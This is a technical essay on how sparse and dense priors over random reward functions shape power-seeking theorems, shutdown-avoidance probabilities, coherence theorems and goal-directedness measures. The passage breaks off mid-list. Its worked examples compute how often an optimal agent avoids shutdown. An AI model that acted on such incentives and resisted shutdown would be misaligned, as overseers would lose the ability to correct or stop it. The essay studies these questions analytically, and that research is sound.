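# Sparse and dense priors over reward functions, and how they bias measures of agency and power

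## Random reward functions and what they are used for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by collecting rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the system can be in. Normally an engineer writes one reward function for the task and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. In a smaller, more theoretical line of work, researchers instead draw many reward functions at random, work out the best behaviour for each, and look for patterns across the draws. The probability distribution they draw from is called a *reward prior*. Researchers have used reward priors to argue that capable artificial agents would tend to avoid shutdown, to measure how much power an agent has in a given position, and to score how far a system behaves as if it had goals.

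These results depend on the prior, especially on how many situations carry any reward. A *dense* reward function is non-zero at most states or transitions between states. A *sparse* one is zero or nearly zero at all but a few. An agent with a sparse reward pursues only one or two things, while nearly everything that happens to an agent with a dense reward affects its reward. A result about one kind of agent may not carry over to the other.

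### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of reaching each state after taking a given action in the current one. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language online essay on some of the theory, uses Pac-Man as an example. The state is the game screen, and the next screen depends only on the current screen and the player's move.

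Rewards come on top. In the simplest version a reward function R gives each state s a number R(s), which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: at γ = 0.5 a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. An agent with γ near 1 is patient. The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted total,

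V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible value from every state. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy and some have many; if the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal.

A *self-loop* is an action that keeps the agent in its current state. A *terminal state* has only self-loops, so the agent stays there forever, and modellers often use one to represent shutdown. An agent in a terminal state with reward r collects r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ).

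One can also compute the value by counting the agent's visits to each state, discounting later visits, multiplying each count by that state's reward, and adding the results. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds its theory on these counts. The environment determines which combinations of counts are possible, and the reward function determines only which combination is best, so a researcher can hold the environment fixed and vary the reward.

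### The hub environment

One very small environment illustrates most of the debate. The agent has two actions in the start state. One leads to shutdown, which is a terminal state. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can move to any of m other terminal states. The agent can never return to an earlier state. With m = 2, this is the game in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where the agent can either eat a candy now and stay in that state, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug.

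Suppose m = 2 and the rewards are 0 at the start, 0.6 at shutdown, 0.1 at the hub, and 0.9 and 0.3 at the two states beyond it. With γ = 0.9, shutdown has a value of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The best plan from the hub is to move to the 0.9 state and stay there, so the hub has a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9/0.1) = 8.2, and the optimal policy goes to the hub. With γ = 0.5, shutdown has a value of 1.2 and the hub has a value of 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.9/0.5) = 1.0, so the optimal policy shuts down. The optimal policy switches at γ = 0.625.

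The reward of 0.6 per step for shutdown represents an agent whose goals shutdown happens to serve, even though a machine that is off collects nothing. If the reward for shutdown were always zero and the reward for every other state were positive, going to the hub would be optimal under every reward function, and there would be nothing to calculate.

Now draw the rewards at random. The simplest choice gives every state its own independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This is an *i.i.d. prior*, short for "independent and identically distributed". Multiplying both values by (1 − γ) turns them into averages per step, so the hub is the better choice when

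(1 − γ) × R(hub) + γ × (the best of the m rewards beyond the hub) > R(shutdown).

The left side always lies between 0 and 1. Because R(shutdown) is uniform on that range, the chance that it falls below the left side is just the left side's expected value. The hub's own reward averages 1/2, and the best of m uniform draws averages m/(m + 1). This gives

P(hub is optimal) = (1 − γ)/2 + γ × m/(m + 1).

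The probability that going to the hub is optimal is about one half for a very impatient agent, whatever the value of m, because only the next state matters. It approaches m/(m + 1) as the agent becomes very patient, which is two thirds for m = 2 and 90% for m = 9. At γ = 0.9, the probabilities are 65% and 86%. The prior itself isn't biased against shutdown, since each terminal state is equally likely to have the highest reward, but the hub gives access to m terminal states.

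### Why draw a reward at random?

Researchers often treat the reward function as random because they don't know what it is. Turner and colleagues give the example of a system about to be deployed in a known environment. The system's exact reward is uncertain because engineers may have added extra terms to guide learning. They also mention reasoning about future agents whose details nobody knows yet.

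The same problem arises in practice in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent first trains without rewards and must then perform well as soon as it is given a reward function. Its designers care about average performance over future tasks, but they do not know how those tasks will be distributed. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) proposes choosing a prior over reward functions and training for average performance under it. The candidates include dense priors, such as independent noise at every state, and sparse ones, such as a reward at a single random target state. Ollivier suggests mixing them, arguing that a mixture has the best chance of covering the tasks the agent will face. A badly chosen prior eventually leads to poor test scores in this setting, but someone who uses a prior to reason about the goals of future AI systems gets no such correction,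 or gets it too late to be useful.

Random rewards can also define what "most goals" means. Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things, such as survival or resources, would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". There are infinitely many possible goals, so we can't simply count the ones that favour survival, but we can measure them with a probability distribution. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explicitly interprets the claim that most goals favour something as the claim that an agent with randomly generated goals will more likely than not pursue it. Tarsney uses decision trees and utilities over final outcomes instead of MDPs, but the idea is the same.

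Tarsney places three conditions on the random draw of a utility function. Swapping which outcome gets which utility must leave the probabilities unchanged, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability, and complete indifference between all outcomes must have probability zero, since a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent. Tarsney deliberately assumes nothing further, not even that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. These conditions are how Tarsney defines ignorance about an agent's goals, and they leave almost entirely open how sparse or dense the prior is. The uniform prior meets them, and so does a prior under which nearly every outcome gets a utility very close to zero and an occasional one gets a utility near 1.

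The choice between sparse and dense reward functions also seems to matter for the philosophical argument about instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a thing can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it whatever else they have to sacrifice. Money would further many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. A reward function for such a person would have many competing non-zero entries, while one for someone who cared only about money would have a single non-zero entry. Part of the disagreement over instrumental convergence can be read as a disagreement about which of these better models an advanced AI system.

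Random reward functions are also used as a standard of comparison when measuring how goal-directed a system is. If the goal is known, there is a natural scale. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a measure that gives a mouse in a maze the lowest score if it moves at random and the highest if it always makes the uniquely best move towards the cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar scale to language models on set tasks, with 0 for random performance and 1 for full use of the model's capabilities.

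Goal-directedness is harder to measure when the goal is unknown. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent behaves optimally and the observer sees everything. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, an online research post, describes a method that doesn't require naming a goal. It draws many reward functions at random, trains a policy on each, and checks whether the policy under study resembles the trained ones. The post calls a policy "coherent" if it looks optimal for sparse rewards, so the definition includes a choice of prior. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such score can be objective, because they think it measures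 how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could give a different result.

### What depends on the prior

Engineers know sparse rewards mainly as an obstacle to learning. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) explains that a learner has very little to learn from if it gets little or no feedback until it has finished the task. Most of the theory is about optimal policies, however hard they would be to find, so sparsity matters there only through its effect on what the optimal policy does.

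In the hub environment, a sparse prior can put a reward of 1 on one of the m + 1 terminal states, picked at random, and 0 everywhere else. Going to the hub is optimal with probability m/(m + 1) at every discount rate above zero. Under the dense uniform prior, the probability is almost the same for patient agents and about one half for very impatient ones. So in this environment, a patient agent with a dense random reward may behave much like an agent with a single goal.

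This raises an awkward question for anyone who computes a measure of power or agency from random rewards. If the prior favours sparse rewards, or if dense rewards lead to the same behaviour as sparse ones, the measure may mostly reflect how agents act when they care about a few end points, and it may be a poor guide to agents that care about what happens along the way. Three kinds of result are at stake:

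- **Coherence theorems** are supposed to show that a system either acts as if it maximised expected utility or wastes resources, a claim that *There are no coherence theorems* disputes and that has little content if, as in an objection that AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* takes up, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.
- **Power-seeking theorems** show that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.
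- **Agency metrics** are numbers meant to express how far a system behaves as if it pursued goals.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure, POWER, depends on the prior, since it averages over the prior how well an agent can do from a given state. If the prior puts reward only on the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* assumes i.i.d. rewards largely to exclude cases like this, such as a prior under which only the candy ever carries a reward. An i.i.d. prior excludes them because it treats all states alike. It can still be extremely sparse, since each state's reward could independently be zero with probability 0.999.

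## Choosing what rewards attach to, and what coherence theorems then show

A researcher has to decide what random rewards attach to before deciding how to spread them. In the hub environment they attach to states, so how the agent reached a state makes no difference. A reward on *state-action pairs*, R(s, a), can also depend on what the agent does in that state. A reward on *transitions*, R(s, a, s′), can depend on where the action leads as well. Tarsney's utilities attach only to final outcomes. The most general option is a utility function over *histories*, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did.

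A world with two states, A and B, shows how much the choice of what rewards attach to matters. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other one, so it has four policies: always stay, always switch, settle in A (stay at A, switch at B) and settle in B (stay at B, switch at A). If rewards attach to states, the only optimal policy is to settle in the state with the larger reward. Always staying and always switching are optimal only when the two rewards are equal, and then every policy is optimal.

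If rewards attach to state-action pairs, all four policies can be uniquely optimal. For example, "always switch" is uniquely optimal if switching gets a reward of 1 in both states and staying gets 0. The same method works for any policy in any MDP. If the action the policy takes in each state gets a reward of 1 and every other action gets 0, the policy receives 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible. So when rewards can depend on actions, saying that an agent maximises some reward function rules out no behaviour.

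Rewards on states have the opposite fault, because they leave out some preferences that seem reasonable at first. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to the next path but never climb back up. Staying forever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50, and routes that switch between paths have their own utilities. No reward function on the three states with a fixed discount rate can reproduce these preferences. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites recent theoretical work suggesting that rewards cannot fully express every meaningful goal. A prior over state rewards therefore rules out some goals, whether it is sparse or dense.

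### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

A long debate about coherence theorems centres on the fact that any policy is optimal for some reward. The case for worrying about coherent agents starts from the claim that the theorems show a very capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. It adds that such an agent pursues goals, and that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goals is dangerous. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) uses "coherence" in a different sense, to mean a close coupling between agent and environment.

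Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that maximising utility does not imply pursuing goals. AI Impacts illustrates his objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each possible history and 0 to anything else, but nobody would call it goal-directed in a worrying sense. Because the utility function can be chosen this freely, behaviour that looks like wasteful circling can also count as coherent. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home, for example, may have wanted to visit Paris. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

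Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts piece, also accepts the logic but replies that probability is what matters. Even if a coherent agent could behave in any way, some behaviours may be more likely than others.

A small calculation with the two-state world supports this. Draw the four state-action rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let γ approach 1. The agent then looks for the loop with the highest average reward: staying at A, staying at B, or switching back and forth. Switching is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, and each of the other two loops is best with probability about 35%. All four policies are optimal for some reward function, but the probability that "always stay" is optimal under this prior is close to zero, because a patient agent in the worse of the two states will nearly always accept a one-time loss of reward to move.

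Grace's other point is about what goes on inside a system. In one example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits this sequence, but if the program made these choices because it weighed money against gym access differently each time, then it, or whoever maintains it, has a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace expects such corrections to produce a less wasteful version of the same program, and thinks they are unlikely to produce one that values odd sequences of purchases. Since waste gets in the way of achieving anything, more coherent systems should on average be more goal-directed. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans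 have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the discussion under the AI Impacts piece that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have such preferences, apart from how it behaves. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character. Health points have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but they would be of little use to someone designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still help greatly in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, and said problems arise when people use utilities to reason about how to design an AI.

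Shah and Grace ended up with similar views. Both accept that a system with some weak drive towards certain outcomes has a reason to become more consistent about them, though neither knows how strong the effect is. Shah was objecting to an earlier step, the inference that an intelligent system must care about anything at all, which no theorem supports. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* keeps Shah's point that coherence is compatible with any history of behaviour. Grace's argument can be read as partly a claim about priors, that some utility functions are much more likely than others to appear in systems people build, and that the twitching creature's is one of the unlikely ones.

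### Allowing reward only at the end

Another response is to restrict what rewards can attach to until coherence rules out some behavior. John Wentworth does this in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), which starts with a game. The player has a whole number between 0 and 99 and ten turns to change it. Each turn, the player chooses one of four operations, including adding 2 and subtracting 1. The score depends only on the final number, and any number can be assigned any score.

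The value of a number at a given turn is the best final score the player can still reach from it. From 23 the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. So the value of 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the values of those four numbers at turn 6. This holds whatever the final scores are. In general,

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach next.

This is a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The usual version has an extra term for the reward collected along the way. A reply under Wentworth's post shows that with this term, if the reward can depend on the time, state and action, one can choose any values and solve the equation for rewards that produce them. Without the term, the values at the last step determine all the earlier ones.

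The same idea gives a test for a policy whose goal is unknown. Whenever the policy moves to one state and could have moved to another, the chosen state must have at least as high a value. The test is whether any set of values satisfies all these inequalities. In the two-state world, a policy that always switches goes from A to B when it could have stayed, so V(B) ≥ V(A). It also goes from B to A when it could have stayed, so V(A) ≥ V(B). Both inequalities hold only if the two values are equal.

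Equal values don't make the policy inconsistent, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything. The test therefore needs a *non-triviality condition*, which requires that the final values are not all the same. With that condition, "always switch" fails, and so does "always stay", because it gives the same two inequalities in the opposite order. The two policies that settle in one state pass.

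In Wentworth's example, a system trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. All three items must then have the same value. Wentworth also considers a stricter rule under which an agent must choose at random between equally good options. A system that always makes the same trades then can't be indifferent, so the cycle is a contradiction.

A follow-up post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), turns this into a theorem for deterministic environments. Suppose that at some time step a policy moves to X from one state and to Y from another, although X and Y were both available from each state. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values every final state equally. According to the theorem,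 every other policy is optimal for some agent that values final states unequally.

How demanding the test is can depend heavily on its rule for ties. Take a world of n states in which the agent can move from any state to any other, and consider policies with one fixed action per state. Such a policy fails only if no two states lead to the same place. Otherwise, some state is never chosen, and the policy passes if that state is given a lower value than the rest. With three states, 6 of the 27 policies fail, and with ten states, only about 0.04% do. But if the agent has to choose at random between ties and has one decision left, the only policies that pass are those that move to the same state from everywhere. That is 3 of the 27 policies with three states, and 10 of the ten billion with ten states.

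Discounting adds further constraints. Suppose only terminal states carry rewards, all positive, and the agent prefers to get them sooner. Reaching a terminal state with value u after d steps is worth γ^d × u. The agent should choose terminal state 1 over terminal state 2 unless the path to 1 is longer by more than

k = ln(u₁/u₂) / ln(1/γ)

steps. With γ = 0.9 and u₁ twice u₂, k is about 6.6, so the agent should accept a detour of six steps but not seven. The threshold has to be the same wherever the agent starts, and the thresholds for different pairs have to add up. An observer can check this without knowing any of the rewards.

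*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* compares the result to electric fields. Any field can be produced by some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, coherence constrains what a policy does at a distance from the things its goal is about. The result does not depend on trades or adversaries trying to exploit the agent, and it extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. If the policy always comes within ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice between two states means their values differ by at most ε. The proof does not hold if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

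The theorem also supports less than the older argument needed. It describes policies that are optimal for some final values, but it gives no reason to think that a capable system will have such values. The objection in *There are no coherence theorems* doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't include the claim that all other systems waste resources. But it can't supply the step missing from the older argument.

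### What the restriction assumes

Allowing reward only at the end is a strong sparsity assumption. Wentworth's game has 100 numbers and 11 points in time, counting the start, so there are 1,100 combinations of number and time. Only the 100 combinations at the end, about 9%, can carry reward. With a thousand turns, the share would be about 0.1%. The reward is sparse only in time, since all 100 final numbers may have different scores, so the assumption is weaker than giving the agent a single goal state. But a policy can fail the test only because the assumption excludes the dense rewards that would make any policy optimal.

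A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates a cost of this. The commenter's example is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity. Suppose Bob might take either of two jobs. In the first, Bob can pay off the debt honestly, and does. In the second, the only way to pay it off is to deceive customers, and Bob stays in debt. If the final states are just "in debt" and "out of debt", the test implies that Bob values them equally, which is false. A reward function with a penalty for deceiving customers explains both choices. Bob plans ahead and has stable preferences, but fails the test because some of those preferences are about how a final state is reached. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is a similar case.

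One could make Bob's choices consistent by recording the deception in the final state, so that "out of debt honestly" and "out of debt by fraud" become different outcomes. But if every state contains a full record of how the agent reached it, no two routes lead to the same state. The policy then never faces the same pair of options twice, so it can't choose inconsistently between them, and some set of final values fits any policy. The test can rule out policies only if whoever builds the model decides which differences between histories don't matter.

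### Utilities over histories and the incentive to avoid shutdown

The same decision affects instrumental convergence. Extend the hub environment so that an agent that avoids shutdown picks one of nine rooms at each of three steps, and can move freely between them. An agent that shuts down sees a blank screen at all three steps. Suppose it can still press nine buttons, but they do nothing. Now draw utilities independently from one continuous distribution, so that each possibility is equally likely to be the best. The chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal depends on what counts as a possibility:

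| Utility depends on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after avoiding it | Chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final observation | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| All three observations | 1 | 729 | 99.9% |
| All actions and observations | 729 | 729 | 50% |

In the last row, pressing dead buttons in a different order counts as a different history, and a random utility function is as sensitive to that difference as to visiting different rooms. The agent therefore has as many options after shutdown as before it. Turner draws the same contrast and concludes that instrumental convergence disappears for utilities over action-observation histories without further assumptions, but can be extremely strong for utilities over observation histories. The theorems about what most reward functions favour extend this kind of count to rewards that are not drawn independently.

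This links instrumental convergence to Shah's objection. Learning that an agent is coherent over observations or final outcomes gives us a reason, under a prior like this one, to expect it to avoid shutdown, but learning that it is coherent over action-observation histories does not. The 50% in the table should not reassure us about real systems, because it comes from a prior that gives useless button presses the same weight as everything else, and few designers would want to build an agent with such goals. A prior that favoured goals about rooms would restore the incentive to avoid shutdown.

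### Kosoy's instrumental reward functions

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) proposes a restriction that allows rewards along the way but not rewards for the agent's own past behaviour. It starts with an agent that cares about things it cannot see directly. One of Kosoy's examples is a person in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity and never sees the life the money saves. The natural model gives the world hidden states and attaches rewards to them, but a modeller could then give different rewards to two states that the agent could never tell apart by observation.

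Kosoy avoids this by defining a state through its observable consequences. An *instrumental state* specifies, for each action, the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that would follow. Two situations with the same predictions for every possible course of action are the same instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, and the reward of a probabilistic mixture of states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities, since no experiment could distinguish the mixture from a lottery between those states.

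Kosoy proves that this is equivalent to a more practical definition. A reward function is instrumental exactly when some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward for the state the world was in when the experiment began. The experiment may require sacrifices or be destructive. In one illustration, an agent that wants paperclips operates machinery inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so makes the machinery thrash about and ruins the paperclips, so most of the time it has to leave the shutter closed and act on what it has learned.

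Kosoy calls a reward *semi-instrumental* if it can also depend on the agent's past observations and actions. Optimality is then trivial again, because for any policy, some semi-instrumental reward makes it optimal whatever the agent believes about its environment. Being optimal for an instrumental reward function seems to be a stronger condition, and Kosoy suggests it is a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

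Bob's penalty for deceiving customers could be part of an instrumental reward function if deceived customers are observably different from others. The twitching creature's utility function generally could not, because it depends on which twitch is due after a given history, and most environments keep no record of that. The restriction to instrumental rewards has the same weakness as Wentworth's test, since rewards could still depend on the agent's actions if the environment kept a perfect log of them. The restriction also doesn't determine whether rewards are sparse, since an instrumental reward can be zero almost everywhere or different in every state at every step.

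### Turning a sparse reward into a dense one

So far sparsity has looked like a property of what an agent cares about. It also depends on how one writes the reward function down, as a result of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) makes clear. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and risk changing which policy is best. The three authors identified a kind of extra reward that never does. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*, and replace the reward for each transition from s to s′ with

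R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The two terms with Φ(s₂) also cancel, and so on. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's value from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking and the optimal ones stay optimal.

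An agent moves along a row of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. It can stay or move one place left or right, except that position 5 is terminal. The only reward is 1 for moving from 4 to 5, so one of the 12 possible transitions, counting the self-loop at the end, has a non-zero reward. Suppose we then apply potential-based shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to each position's number. Moving right from 1, 2 and 3 now earns 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and moving from 4 to 5 earns 1.5. Each move to the left earns less than −1, and staying put earns between −0.5 and −0.1 per step. All 12 transitions now have non-zero rewards. The return from going straight to the goal from position 1 falls from 0.729 to −0.271. This drop of 1 is exactly the potential of position 1, and the return of every other policy from there falls by the same amount.

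If the reward is zero everywhere, shaping it with the same potential makes it non-zero at all 12 transitions, but the agent is still indifferent between all policies. A non-triviality condition therefore has to concern values or policies, as Wentworth's does, and not just require that the reward function have non-zero entries.

Shaping is a natural test for any proposed prior because it changes the reward without changing the preferences between policies. It adds a term that depends on the next state, so it usually turns a reward on states alone into a reward on transitions. A prior over state rewards then contains the original reward but not the shaped one. A prior over transition rewards can contain both, but a sparse prior and a dense one will treat them very differently.

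Recent work on language-model-style agents includes another way of spreading out a sparse reward, and this one does change behaviour. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) studies policies made by conditioning a model of an agent's actions on success. In its example, a runner in a mountain race chooses between two paths. The forest path gives a 3/4 chance of winning whatever the runner does next. The ridge path leads to certain victory if the runner later takes the right fork, and into a chasm otherwise. If the model assumes random choices at the fork, it gives the ridge a 1/2 chance of winning, and the conditioned policy takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But that policy would always take the right fork, so the ridge is the better choice.

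Karwowski and Douglas call this failure to anticipate one's own later actions *incoherence*, and prove that retraining the model on its own actions reduces incoherence and improves the results. They also show that this retraining amounts to repeatedly adding the policy's own preferences between actions to the reward. This spreads a reward that was originally only at the finish over the whole MDP. Each round also changes the policy, whereas potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies.

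Shaping is much less effective at making a dense reward sparse. In the row of five positions, a potential has five adjustable numbers, one for each position. If all 12 transitions have independent random rewards, a potential can bring five of them to zero. For instance, setting the potential equal to the optimal value of each position removes the reward from every optimal move. With probability 1, no potential can remove a sixth, so at least seven rewards stay non-zero, and a typical dense random reward is not a shaped version of a very sparse one. It may still have the same optimal policy as a sparse reward, since reward functions can agree on the best policy while ranking the others differently.

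## Choosing how rewards are spread

After deciding whether to attach rewards to states, state-action pairs or transitions, a researcher needs a rule for drawing the reward values. The same rules work in all three cases. The formulas below use states where possible, and N is the number of transitions in the environment.

### Dense and smooth priors

The simplest rule draws every reward independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] or [−1, 1]. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, draw a reward from [−1, 1] for every transition and then pick at random from the policies that are optimal for those rewards. They call this *uniform reward sampling* (URS). Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. They suggest independent draws when no other information is available,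 and a uniform distribution for someone with no prior view about the rewards. A uniform prior still assumes that rewards near the maximum are as common as middling ones. With 100 states and rewards between 0 and 1, about ten states will have a reward above 0.9, so the agent has several places to go that are almost equally good.

Under a dense prior, the choice between [0, 1] and [−1, 1] doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Doubling every reward and then subtracting 1 converts the first range to the second. This doubles every policy's value and then lowers it by 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking stays the same. This holds only if the agent keeps collecting rewards forever, including in terminal states. If rewards stop at a terminal state, an agent with mostly negative rewards has a reason to get there quickly.

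Ollivier uses Gaussian *white noise*, in which each r(s) comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the share of the training data in which the agent is in state s. A state that makes up 25% of the data typically gets a reward of size around 2, and one that makes up 1% gets around 10. The draws are independent, but they are identically distributed only if the data cover all states equally. The variance is scaled this way so that if a state is split into two equal halves, the average reward over the halves has the same distribution as the original state's reward.

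White noise allows neighbouring states to have completely unrelated rewards. Ollivier's *Dirichlet prior* makes this less likely by giving each reward function a probability density proportional to

exp(−½ × [average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × average of r(s)²]),

where the first average covers the observed moves from a state s to the next state s′. The constant α is positive. Without it, adding the same number to every reward would leave the density unchanged, and the formula would not define a probability distribution. In the two-state world, suppose the agent in the data spent half its time in each state and switched on half of its moves. The rewards at A and B then have a correlation of 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.91 for α = 0.1. States count as neighbours if the agent moves from one to the other, so two spots on opposite sides of a wall can still have very different rewards.

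Ramachandran and Amir build a smooth prior from knowledge of one task, an adventure game in which the agent searches a dungeon for treasure. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, such as whether a door is locked. Neighbours probably have similar rewards, because the door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure.

### Sparse priors

The main sparse priors differ in how many rewards they include and where they put them:

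| Prior | How to draw the reward function |
|---|---|
| Single goal | Pick one state s* with probability ρ(s*). Set r(s*) = 1/ρ(s*) and all other rewards to 0. |
| Scattered goals | Pick a number k, then k goal states in the same way and k random weights w₁, …, w_k. Each goal i adds c_k × w_i/ρ(s) to the reward of its state s, where c_k is a scaling factor. |
| Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) | Pick k from 1 to N with equal probability, then k different transitions. Draw their rewards from [−1, 1] and set the rest to 0. |
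| Fixed share | As in USS, but with k always equal to 1% of N. |
| Terminal states only | Draw a reward from [−1, 1] for each terminal state and set the rest to 0. |

Ollivier proposes the single-goal and scattered-goal priors. Dividing the reward by ρ(s*) matters when there are infinitely many states, such as positions on a continuous map, because the agent's chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero and a reward of 1 there would be worth nothing. USS comes from Xu, Ngo and Soto. Xu and Rivera (2024) add the fixed share of 1% for larger settings in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. The fixed share makes little sense in a small environment, since 1% of 40 transitions is less than one transition.

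A terminal-only prior allows rewards only in terminal states, but there may be many of these. In the hub environment with nine states beyond the hub, ten of the twelve states are terminal, so the prior is close to dense. The two-state world has no terminal states, so every reward is zero.

As with potential-based shaping, a single goal can be written as a dense reward. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent −1 at every step until it reaches the goal and 0 afterwards. Adding 1 to every reward turns this into an ordinary goal, with 0 before arrival and 1 at every step after.

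### Heavy-tailed priors

A reward function with no zeros can still be sparse in effect if its rewards are drawn from a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and occasionally an enormous one. We can compare distributions by dividing the size that only 1% of draws exceed by the median size. The ratio is about 2 for a uniform distribution on [−1, 1], 3.8 for a Gaussian, 6.6 for a Laplace distribution (which has a sharp peak at zero) and 64 for a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. A patient agent with Cauchy rewards can often ignore all but a few of them.

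Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems in which most states have negligible rewards. A Gaussian seems a weak choice for this, because narrowing it shrinks all rewards in proportion and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Xu and Rivera, and Xu, Ngo and Soto before them, suggest getting sparse rewards by drawing from a "high-variance distribution" and possibly discarding draws below some threshold. Similarly, high variance alone is not enough, since widening the range from [−1, 1] to [−100, 100] raises the variance ten-thousandfold and changes no optimal policy. The sparsity comes from either a heavy tail or the threshold.

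For planning problems, where a few states are goals and the rest have low rewards, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. But their formula is symmetric, so half of the states get more than half the maximum reward, and about 20% get a reward in the top tenth of the range. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would fit their description better.

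Signal processing has a more general theory of sparse noise. Unser, Tafti and Sun (2011), in *A unified formulation of Gaussian vs. sparse stochastic processes*, rank Gaussian noise as the least sparse. Noise made of separate impulses at random times is sparser, and more so the rarer the impulses are. Heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance is the sparsest, although it has no gaps. A reward function can likewise be sparse because most of its values are exactly zero or because a few values are much larger than the rest.

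### Rewards from random functions

Frans and colleagues wanted an agent that could take on a new task after seeing the rewards of only 32 states. Independent noise is useless for this, because the rewards of some states then reveal nothing about the others. They drew a third of their training rewards from each of three sources:

- Goals picked at random from the data. The researchers made sure that the goal was always among the states the agent saw.
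- Linear functions, which multiply each feature of the state, such as a speed or a joint angle, by a random weight from [−1, 1] and add up the results. Each weight had a 90% chance of being set to zero.
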